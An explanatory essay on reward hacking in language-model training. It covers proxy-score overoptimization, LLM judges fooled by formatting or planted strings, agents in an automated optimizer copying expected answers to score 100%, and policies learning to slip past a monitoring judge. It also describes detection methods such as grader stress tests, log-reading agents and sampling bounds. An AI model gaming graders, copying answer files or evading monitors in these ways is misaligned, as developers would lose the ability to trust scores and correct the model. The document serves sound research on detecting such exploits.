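Developers can also look for trouble in the score, which the training software records at every step. If the score drops, somebody will probably ask why. But training is meant to raise the score, so an exploit that raises it looks like progress.

### A peak that the score doesn't show

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can train against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human raters would have had to provide a great many preference labels, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained policies against those smaller models. The smaller model's score for a policy's answers was the proxy score, and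 the gold model's score counted as the true reward.

They plotted both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. If x is the square root of this divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

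$$R(x) = x\,(\alpha - \beta \ln x)$$

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The slope of the curve is α − β ln x − β, which is zero at

$$x_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Beyond this point the true reward falls. It returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked, whatever the values of α and β.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it seemed to end up growing roughly in a straight line with x. The table therefore uses an invented proxy score of 1.2x and two imaginary reward models, both with α = 1. Model A has β = 0.4 and model B has β = 0.5. (In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β was smaller for larger ones.)

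| Distance x | Proxy score, A and B | True reward, A | True reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.78 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1.70 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.79 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks at a distance x of about 4.5 for A and 2.7 for B, but the proxy score is the same for both and never stops rising. In the experiments, x grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a run reaches x = 10 after 1,000 steps, training has been making the policy worse since about step 450 with A and step 270 with B. The developer could calculate the peak from the formula if they knew α and β, but finding those requires measuring the true reward.

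*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers normally watch both the score and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and that neither shows the decline until someone runs a separate evaluation. A common safeguard is to penalise this divergence, but in Gao's set-up the penalty gave a higher proxy score at any given divergence without a measurable gain in true reward.

Before the peak in true reward, a developer who takes a rising score for progress is right. If the reward model's errors were only random noise, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, just more slowly. If that noise had a quarter of the variance of true quality, about 80% of each gain in the proxy score would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from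 ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods without a separate reward model. It also used a model in place of human raters, measuring true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

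Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a similar decline with an LLM judge and could check it against known answers. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths, with a reward that depended on the probability the model itself gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when they trained the model on the right answers. When they kept training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward went on rising. The solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

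Adding three other models as judges didn't prevent the collapse, but it made the reward curve smoother, so training would have looked healthier to someone watching only that curve.

### One odd run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that a research team found by accident. The team was training models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at maths or factual questions. It tried four base models with each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared the policy's answer with the right one and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

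These questions came from HotpotQA, a public set. To see whether the models were improving in general, the team also tested them on 150 questions from SimpleQA, which it never used in training. A held-out test like this shows whether a model has just memorised its training questions. It is less useful for detecting exploitation of the judge, because GPT-4o graded this test as well.

In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. Its SimpleQA score stayed at about 5% for 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

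Su first checked whether the model's responses contained the right answer, or at least its significant words. The table shows some of the results for SimpleQA.

| Model | GPT-4o judged correct | Contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, one of the mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

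The suspicious model did no better than the base model by this measure. GPT-4o had accepted about 47 of its 150 responses, and about 40 of those didn't contain the right answer.

GPT-4o's acceptance rate reached about 95% on the training curve but is only 31.3% in the table. Su says the table comes from a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, but doesn't explain why the figure is so much lower. The post's summary also says that only 6.7% of the "correct" responses contained the right answer, whereas the main text and the table give 6.7% of all responses. The table must be right, since 7 of the 47 accepted responses is about 15%. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that GPT-4o accepted many wrong answers, but 31.3% is the safer figure for its acceptance rate.

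Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five more times, in case the first grading was a fluke. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, with a standard deviation of about one point, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. This consistency, normally a reason to trust a judge, meant that the error was a bias, which training can exploit, rather than noise.

The bias favoured a certain layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspicious model's responses had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. More than half also had a section of invented "Key context". To test whether layout alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to every model's responses without changing the answers, then graded them again. The other models in the published table gained 7 to 13 points. The suspicious model gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4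 on HotpotQA. When GPT-5 reformatted the responses, the other models gained 12 to 17 points and the suspicious model scored lower on both tests, probably because its original layout suited the judge better than the new one.

A rewriter might also have corrected some answers, and Su doesn't report checking for that. But the suspicious model's answers were mostly wrong too, so corrections should have raised its score as well.

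The team then switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. But it uses the new judge for both training and testing, so another exploit could again raise both scores at once. The team would notice another jump to 95%, but might miss a slow rise of ten points.

### Exploits that rise slowly or appear in every run

A sudden jump in score isn't proof of an exploit. Rentschler and Roberts's policy really did improve from 30% to over 90% in a short run, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment that learned to write fake refusals only looked as if they had suddenly become good writers. Su had a better reason for suspicion because, in the other 15 runs, a larger model trained on the same questions with the same judge had stayed at 4% on SimpleQA, which made it hard to believe that the smaller one had learned the answers.

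Suppose all 16 policies had instead gradually started to use more headers and bullet points. Su's reformatting test suggests that each policy's SimpleQA score might have risen by around ten points, from about 5% to about 15%. The team would have had no normal run to compare these scores with. A gain of that size on a held-out test looks like a good result, and the team might well have published it.

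ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often over several generations of models, which is an example of an exploit that models shared. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) attributes the mentions to a reward model for the Nerdy personality. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI learned this by counting the word, not from a test score. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, the previous model also mentioned goblins often, so it couldn't serve as a clean baseline.

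Some exploits spread suddenly because each success makes the next more likely. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of outputs and training doubles its odds every 40 steps. It stays below 5% of outputs for about 230 steps, reaches half at around step 400 and reaches 95% about 170 steps after that. The jump therefore becomes visible long after the exploit first appears. On a test of 150 questions with a score near 5%, chance moves the result by about two points, which would hide an exploit that had spread to 1% of answers.

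Two sets of experiments show this kind of growth. In those by Lyu and colleagues, a planted string had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it met their test for exploitation, a lasting rise of at least five percentage points. The string met the test sooner when the policy collected these rewards more often at the start. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models primed by fine-tuning began to cheat on number puzzles within 100 steps, and in two of them cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of outputs.

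The policy may also be learning skills useful for exploitation before any of this shows. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that it first learns to judge whether an answer is right and to predict whether the proxy will accept it.

Difficult tasks make a sudden takeover more likely. In Lyu's experiments, strings took over only on problems that the policy rarely solved. The version of GRPO used there gives an exploit an advantage of about +2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers to earn a reward, but only about +0.54 if six of the eight do. A low starting score also leaves more room for a jump, so developers are most likely to spot an exploit in the curve when the task is hard. If the policy already scores 80%, an exploit can add at most 20 points, which real learning could easily explain.

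Repeating a run can help reveal exploitation, since it doesn't always start at the same time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and records when at least half of each run's outputs were cheating. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median time for five more gave an average error of about 24%. A developer with two identical runs might therefore see one score pull ahead for a while, but the scores look alike again once the exploit has taken over both runs. Many developers can also afford only one run of their largest model.

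Planted strings and known loopholes either work or they don't, so a policy can easily switch to them suddenly. Exploitation of a preference for length or confidence can instead grow slightly in every answer. The curves in Gao's study bent smoothly, but the researchers warned that more capable policies might deliberately manipulate the reward model and abruptly break the pattern. There is no good count of slow-growing exploits because they are the hardest to discover.

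### Software that keeps whatever scores higher

In some systems, no person judges whether a higher score means improvement. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running programs that improve AI agents automatically. One language model rewrites an agent's instructions, the system tests the agent, and the software keeps the new instructions if the score hasn't fallen. The model's parameters don't change, but the system still searches for whatever instructions score well.

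In the most obvious failures, agents got perfect scores. Agents reviewing commercial contracts had access to a folder of earlier test results, including the expected answers. They copied these answers and passed all 47 cases. Without access to the files, the same agents passed 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, agents that could cheat always scored 100%, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

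A mistake in the tests exposed the exploit. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of the rules. No sensible reading of the contract supports that, so only an agent that had seen the expected answer could pass. If an agent using the exploit had scored 90% and failed that case, it would have looked like a good agent.

Imperfect scores were more misleading. In one set of tests, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The system found that the judge favored certain keywords and told the agent to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

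An early prototype produced a small improvement that was false. The system was meant to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the testing software filled each gap with a 3. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's own scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken judge as the best so far. A person discovered this in an audit, which an improvement of only 0.04 is unlikely to have prompted.

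An error that wrongly lowers a score is less likely to last than one that wrongly raises it, because the next round starts from changes that seemed to be improvements. When a change in format made the testing software crash on correct answers, the run either stopped or scored 0%, and the system immediately went back to the old instructions.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is when developers measure it on the same examples they used to tune it. After tuning on 15 software repositories, Wahi's judge gave the same score as human engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference scores on only 51.9%. However, engineers had scored only those 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement with another model. Because the test sets were small and all the agents and judges came from one model family,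 Wahi's report is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

### Human ratings rise too

People's approval can also rise for the wrong reasons. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval of programs rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed, and users in OpenAI's A/B tests favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. A rising score can therefore mislead developers whether it comes from people or a model. Any difference in how long the exploit lasts must come from how developers collect and check the scores.

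Human ratings cost much more than model ratings. To show reliably that people prefer a new version 55% of the time rather than 50%, a developer needs about 900 comparisons. At the prices Lambert gives, that costs at least $900 with people and less than $9 with a model. A developer can afford to have a model test the policy every few steps, but might ask people only two or three times in a run. This makes an exploit that spreads suddenly easier to notice with a model grader, because a jump between two widely spaced human tests looks the same as steady progress.

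The low price also makes it tempting to use the training judge for testing. Research practice varies. Su's team used GPT-4o for both, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policies with a separate panel of three judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, only for testing, but one of its two training judges was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family.

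*How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write how-to instructions, gives an idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 13.2 points under the judge used in training and by about 9.2 under GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could be a sign of exploitation, but the judges also used the scale differently. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, gained slightly more under GPT-5 than under the training judge. For all three models tested, at least 64% of the gain also appeared under the outside judges, so most of the apparent progress was probably real.

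Fresh human ratings also provide a separate check on a reward model and can correct it. Gao and colleagues worked out what this correction would be worth. If developers retrain the reward model at regular intervals, so that training consists of k rounds, the true reward at distance x increases by

$$\beta\,x \ln k$$

With model A in the table and four rounds, the true reward at x = 10 would be about 6.3 instead of 0.8, and the peak would move from 4.5 to about 18. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Later rounds also help less, since going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues likewise report that repeated retraining on human feedback brings diminishing gains.

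The calculation also assumes that the human raters are right. Gao and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover raters' mistakes, such as being fooled by the robot's false grasp. When raters make such mistakes, a rising human score is as misleading as a model judge's.

Human raters disagree with each other more visibly than a single model judge disagrees with itself. Evaluators in Wen's study accepted 47.9% of the trained policy's wrong programs. If five people judged each program independently, all five would accept only about 2.5% of the wrong ones. The real figure would be higher, because nearly everyone accepts some of the wrong programs. People also reject some correct programs. But five people's verdicts on a wrong answer would often include an objection, whereas GPT-4o's five gradings of Su's responses were almost always the same.

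This advantage is smaller where a model's judgements closely match people's. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), LLM judges provided both the reward and the test scores. The three researchers checked the test judge by rating 150 responses for harm themselves, without knowing which stage of training each response came from. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.79 against the average of two researchers' ratings, and the third researcher scored 0.81. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so they trusted it to track changes over training but not to measure absolute levels of harm.

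Disagreement among human raters helps only if someone looks at it. Developers usually turn ratings into an average or a reward model's score, and the average can rise from 50% to 64% while a third of the raters keep objecting to the same fault.

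## Checks that find an exploit of a grader sooner

Most of the delays described so far came from choices that developers could have made differently. Su's team used GPT-4o to grade both the training questions and the test questions, and nobody at OpenAI compared outputs with and without goblins until staff and users had noticed the creatures. If choices like these explain most of the delay, checks that take fairly little effort should remove most of it, whereas if the delay is inherent in model grading, exploits should go unnoticed even with the checks. Developers can check a grader before training, watch the outputs during training, and have people read a sample, though each of these misses a different kind of exploit.

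### Testing the grader before training

The most direct test is to give the grader bad answers and see which ones it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a way to do this for graders written in code. The method runs a strict checker and a faulty one, such as one that treats the first number in a response as the final answer, on the same answers. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepts is a false positive. In the paper's experiments, the false positives followed patterns, so a simple search could find them reliably, and a policy in training might too. But the method needs a strict checker, and nobody has one for essays.

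Another check is to alter outputs known to be correct and see whether the grader's verdict changes only when it should. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, does this with sequences of actions. During training with an early version of its grader, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the grader's LLM judge, which then accepted wrong actions. Adding a check on style stopped the exploit. Small changes to correct actions would probably not have exposed this flaw, because nobody would think to add irrelevant code to them.

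These tests show what a grader accepts, but not which flaw a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues predict this from a pattern's *exposure*, which is the share of the policy's outputs that follow the pattern multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Their policy wrote 256 outputs per training step, so they express exposure as the number of rewards the pattern should earn in each step:

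$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of outputs} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

At the start of one run, the policy wrote "{" in 2.46% of its outputs and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. This gave "{" an exposure of about 4.3 rewards per step and "Thought process:" about 1.5. The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40, although the judge accepted "Thought process:" on more problems.

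To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues used seven judges and 14 patterns in 36 main training runs. They planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the policy's fine-tuning examples and rotated these shares between runs, so that a pattern with a high false-positive rate was common in some runs and rare in others. They recorded their predictions before training. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the most common in only two.

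Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation started. The formula fitted to these runs gives about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and about 67 at an exposure of 4. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to read outputs, but should start well before the predicted step, because in six further runs with only two planted patterns each, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of that step.

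All the exploitation happened on problems that the policy rarely solved, where an accepted answer stands out more from its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, GRPO gives each accepted one the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.87. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which lowers the advantage to 0.70. For training to reinforce an exploit, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. A string that fools the judge half the time meets that condition only on the hard problems. Developers with little time for testing should therefore start with the tasks that are hardest for their policy.

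*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, supports this account. In one study, researchers gave a checker a fault that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and the policy's share of right answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a fault produced the false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

The main weakness of Lyu's evidence is that the researchers planted the patterns. In runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, so nobody has tested the prediction on an exploit that arose by itself. A developer also can't calculate the exposure of a pattern that isn't on the list. Repairing the listed flaws one at a time may not help much. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had dominated a run and repeated the training, another became dominant only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

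A test of the grader done before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A policy might become harder to grade as it improves during training, although Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

Another way to forecast an exploit is to let it happen in small training runs. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few of these runs and predicts when cheating will dominate a larger one. The order it chose for training tasks allowed 96.6% more training before cheating took over. This method works only if the cheating in the small runs can be detected, because the simulator learns from it.

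### Watching a planted bias spread

With a forecast, the developer still has to notice the exploit when it begins. Wang and colleagues studied how well software can detect exploits, using runs in which they knew what the exploit was and roughly when it began.

The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, with two judges. The first graded each answer against a rubric, and its score, which they call the clean score, was the reference for quality. The second added 0.5 to that score when it found a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy trained on the total, or proxy score, so the researchers could track it separately from the clean score. To check the first judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

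The team planted four biases, one at a time, in each of two kinds of task: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It never learned to exploit the reward for polite phrases in the instruction task or for a certain layout in the health task, perhaps because answers with those features were rare at the start.

For each exploited bias, the researchers dated the onset to the step at which the proxy score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result as the onset, with the earliest and latest results as a range. The table compares these dates with the estimates of two automatic detectors.

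| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing phrases | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Closings such as "feel free" | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| The word "empower" and its relatives | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
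| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

Most of the exploits that began early were habits that good answers already contained. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Polite closings were about as common in good health answers as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them by step 68. Exploits like this are harder to find because a habit that often accompanies good work spreads quickly and is easy to mistake for part of that work.

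Five of the researchers also tested whether people could see the exploits. They labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without knowing which training step each answer came from. The labels were no sign of the feature, some sign of it and heavy use of it. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, and at least four agreed on 101. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. So people can recognise these exploits consistently once somebody has described them. The labellers knew which feature to look for, though, and the published results don't show at which step a person would first have noticed something. An engineer with no description would probably have a much lower d.

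The fixed monitor in the table wasn't given a description either. It was a language model that read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six exploits, and showing it the proxy score didn't help. A health answer that ends by inviting further questions looks normal to a reader who can't compare it with early answers, which seldom ended that way.

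The agent did better because it could compare steps. It had the prompts, the rubrics, the policy's answers and their total scores, but not the clean scores. In a typical search, it compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and wrote a short program to count it. Then it narrowed down the steps at which the count began to rise. It found all six exploits and dated their onsets to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. General coding agents based on Claude also found all six, but some of their dates were far off, including one that was 302 steps too early.

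The agent's average error was 20 steps when it read the logs after training had ended and could see which habits had lasted. An agent working during training would have less evidence, so it might take more than 20 steps to detect an exploit. The onset used here also comes after the exploit starts to grow, since the feature already had to appear in at least 15% of the top-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs with an exploit, so we don't know how often it would raise a false alarm in a run without one.

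The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. It described the polite closings as padding with commentary about the answer. In the run that rewarded closings such as "feel free", it blamed growing length, even though it cited that phrase as evidence. A person would have to work out what the judge was rewarding, which was also the hard part for the teams in the auditing game. With a real grader, that person could test each explanation by removing the feature it names from an answer and having the grader score the answer again.

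These exploits may also have been easier to find than natural ones. The second judge rewarded "empower" and polite closings because the researchers had instructed it to, so the agent had no reason to share that bias. The agent might well have shared a natural bias, as the studies of correlated errors suggest, because its own model and the judges all came from the Qwen family.

Public benchmarks would have been a poor substitute for reading the logs. After the policy learned to praise itself in the instruction task, its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check. But its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. Training without the planted bias had lowered that score to 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have preferred the policy that praised itself. Wang and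 colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge happened to have the same bias toward self-praise.

### Rewriting answers to test the score

Su's reformatting test, which showed that GPT-4o favoured a certain layout, took place after the team had become suspicious. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn the same idea into a routine check. Their software rewrites an answer five times with a different format but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It also rewrites the answer five times with changed wording or content but the same format. The judge then scores all the versions, and the software calculates

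$$G = \frac{\text{points lost by changing format}}{\text{points lost by changing format} + \text{points lost by changing content}}$$

If an answer loses 0.3 points when its format changes and 0.1 when its content changes, G is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The software flags values above 0.6 because most of such a score seems to depend on presentation. The ratio makes sense only when both changes lower the score. In one of the paper's examples, the loss from changing the content is negative, which puts G above 1, although the paper says G always lies between 0 and 1.

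The researchers used this test alongside two others. One tracks how closely the judge's scores follow people's ratings, and the other looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. Human raters had labelled 1,200 pairs of responses from policies at various stages of training, and about 17% of these involved exploitation. The combined system found between 75% and 79% of the exploited cases, and between 72% and 74% of its alarms were correct. (The paper gives slightly different figures in different places.)

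The alarms would be less reliable early in a run, when exploits are still rare. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 6.2%, so if only 1% of answers contained an exploit, roughly eight out of nine alarms would be false. A rise in the number of alarms would be more informative than any single alarm, as with disagreements in a panel of judges.

In training runs with ten checkpoints, the system typically warned three checkpoints before people preferred the trained policy's answers less than half the time. This comparison favors the system, because raters who only choose between answers may notice a bad habit well before it makes them choose the other answer. Part of the warning also came from human ratings. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's preferences fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run, and the system reacted to this fall at the fourth checkpoint.

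The human ratings mattered most for exploits unrelated to format. The researchers collected 450 answers that contained confident falsehoods, flattering agreement or invented citations. Changing the format exposed only 12% to 18% of them, because a false claim is as convincing in a paragraph as in a list. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings exposed 67% to 71%. Changing the format can therefore replace human ratings for format exploits, but it does little against plausible wrong answers, which also fool hurried human raters. Those answers need to be checked against facts, as in Su's search for the right answer in each response.

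A check can become less reliable once a developer builds it into the reward and penalises every answer it flags, because policies sometimes learn to exploit the check's flaws as well as the grader's. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that when an LLM judge monitored a policy learning to program, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. It also reports that the judge was slightly worse at catching such answers. A developer who uses one check for penalties therefore needs a different one to find out whether the first still works.

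### Reading 300 outputs

A person can still read some of the answers alongside all these methods. The useful question is how much someone learns from reading a random sample and finding no exploit.

If an exploit appears in a share p of outputs, a sample of m outputs misses it completely with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

$$p = \frac{3}{m}$$

Someone who reads 300 random outputs without finding an exploit can say with 95% confidence that it appears in no more than about 1% of all outputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when nobody in a trial has had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying such effects, warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that researchers must ask how thoroughly anyone looked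 for harm.

The same warning applies here, because the rule assumes that the reader would recognise the exploit every time. If the reader recognises it with probability d, the limit becomes

$$p = \frac{3}{m \times d}$$

A reader would almost always notice a lone colon in place of an answer, so d is practically 1 and the limit stays at 1%. If the reader catches an exploit half the time, they can only rule out shares above 2%. If they catch it 2% of the time, the limit is 50%, so the exploit could be in almost half of all outputs and still have escaped notice. Reading answers one at a time therefore works well for finding absurd exploits but is nearly useless for finding ones like the goblins.

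A limit of 1% can also leave many exploited outputs undetected in a large run. If 2,000 environments each produce the same number of outputs, 1% of the total could be every output from 20 of them. Ruling out exploits that affect a single environment would require reading a few outputs from each. Reading three from each would mean 6,000 outputs, which would take a team or a model to read.

There are two easy ways to make reading more effective. The first is to read the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of all outputs, all of them in the top tenth by score. It then appears in 10% of that tenth, so 30 outputs from there are about as likely to include it as 300 random outputs. By the onset dates in Wang's experiment, the exploits had reached at least 15% of the top-scoring answers, so 20 of those answers would have had a 96% chance of including one.

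The second check is to read early and late answers to similar prompts side by side. Wang and colleagues recommend a version of this to human auditors, who should first find a habit that seems to have changed, then count how often it appears at widely spaced steps and read more closely where the count starts to rise. This helps with habits that look innocent in any single answer, but not with false claims, which the reader still has to check.

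These checks cost much less than having people rate outputs throughout training. Suppose training from human feedback takes 30,000 labels, which would cost $30,000 at the low end of Lambert's estimate. A developer who reads 300 outputs at each of ten points in a run would read 3,000 in total. Even if careful reading cost $5 per output, that would be $15,000. Human raters who are still reading new outputs would see the exploit more often, but they couldn't report it without a comment box.

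### What a developer can do to a grader but not to a rater

A developer can test a model grader as often as necessary. Testing one of Lyu's judges with 14 strings on 471 problems took 6,594 verdicts. At Lambert's prices, that many verdicts would cost less than $66 from a model and at least $6,594 from human raters. Human raters would also soon realise that somebody was testing them and look at the next answer with more suspicion than usual.

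The comparison isn't quite fair, because people would reject a lone "{" the first time they saw it. To find human raters' weaknesses before training, a developer would need wrong answers good enough to convince them. Writing thousands of those is hard, and recognising them afterwards requires somebody who knows the correct answers. The policy usually produces such answers for the first time during training, as it did in Wen's study. Developers can therefore find a model grader's crudest flaws in advance with little effort, but they have no comparable way to find out what will persuade people.

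Developers can also keep a grader unchanged for as long as they want, which makes it easy to compare scores from different points in a run. For developers who update the grader during training, Akter and colleagues propose keeping a frozen copy and running the stress tests on it, so that any change in the results comes from the policy. They haven't tested the idea.

But training tests the same grader even more. In one of Lyu's runs, the policy submitted 76,800 answers to the judge, nearly 12 times as many as the researchers had used to test it, and the policy wasn't limited to their list of 14 strings. A developer who tests a grader only once will usually have searched for exploits less thoroughly than the policy does.

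How much these checks shorten the delay therefore depends on the exploit. They should usually catch meaningless strings and a preference for headers quickly. Habits that spread are harder to catch, but the agent in Wang's experiment found six of them from the logs for a few cents each. The main exception is confident falsehoods, which are just as much of a problem when people give the scores. Human raters read responses as part of scoring them, but model grading removes that reading, so somebody has to plan it and pay for it.

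A model could supply the 30,000 labels in the example for less than $300, which leaves about $29,700. At $99 an hour, that could pay an expert to spend an hour on each of 300 answers, checking every claim against its source.
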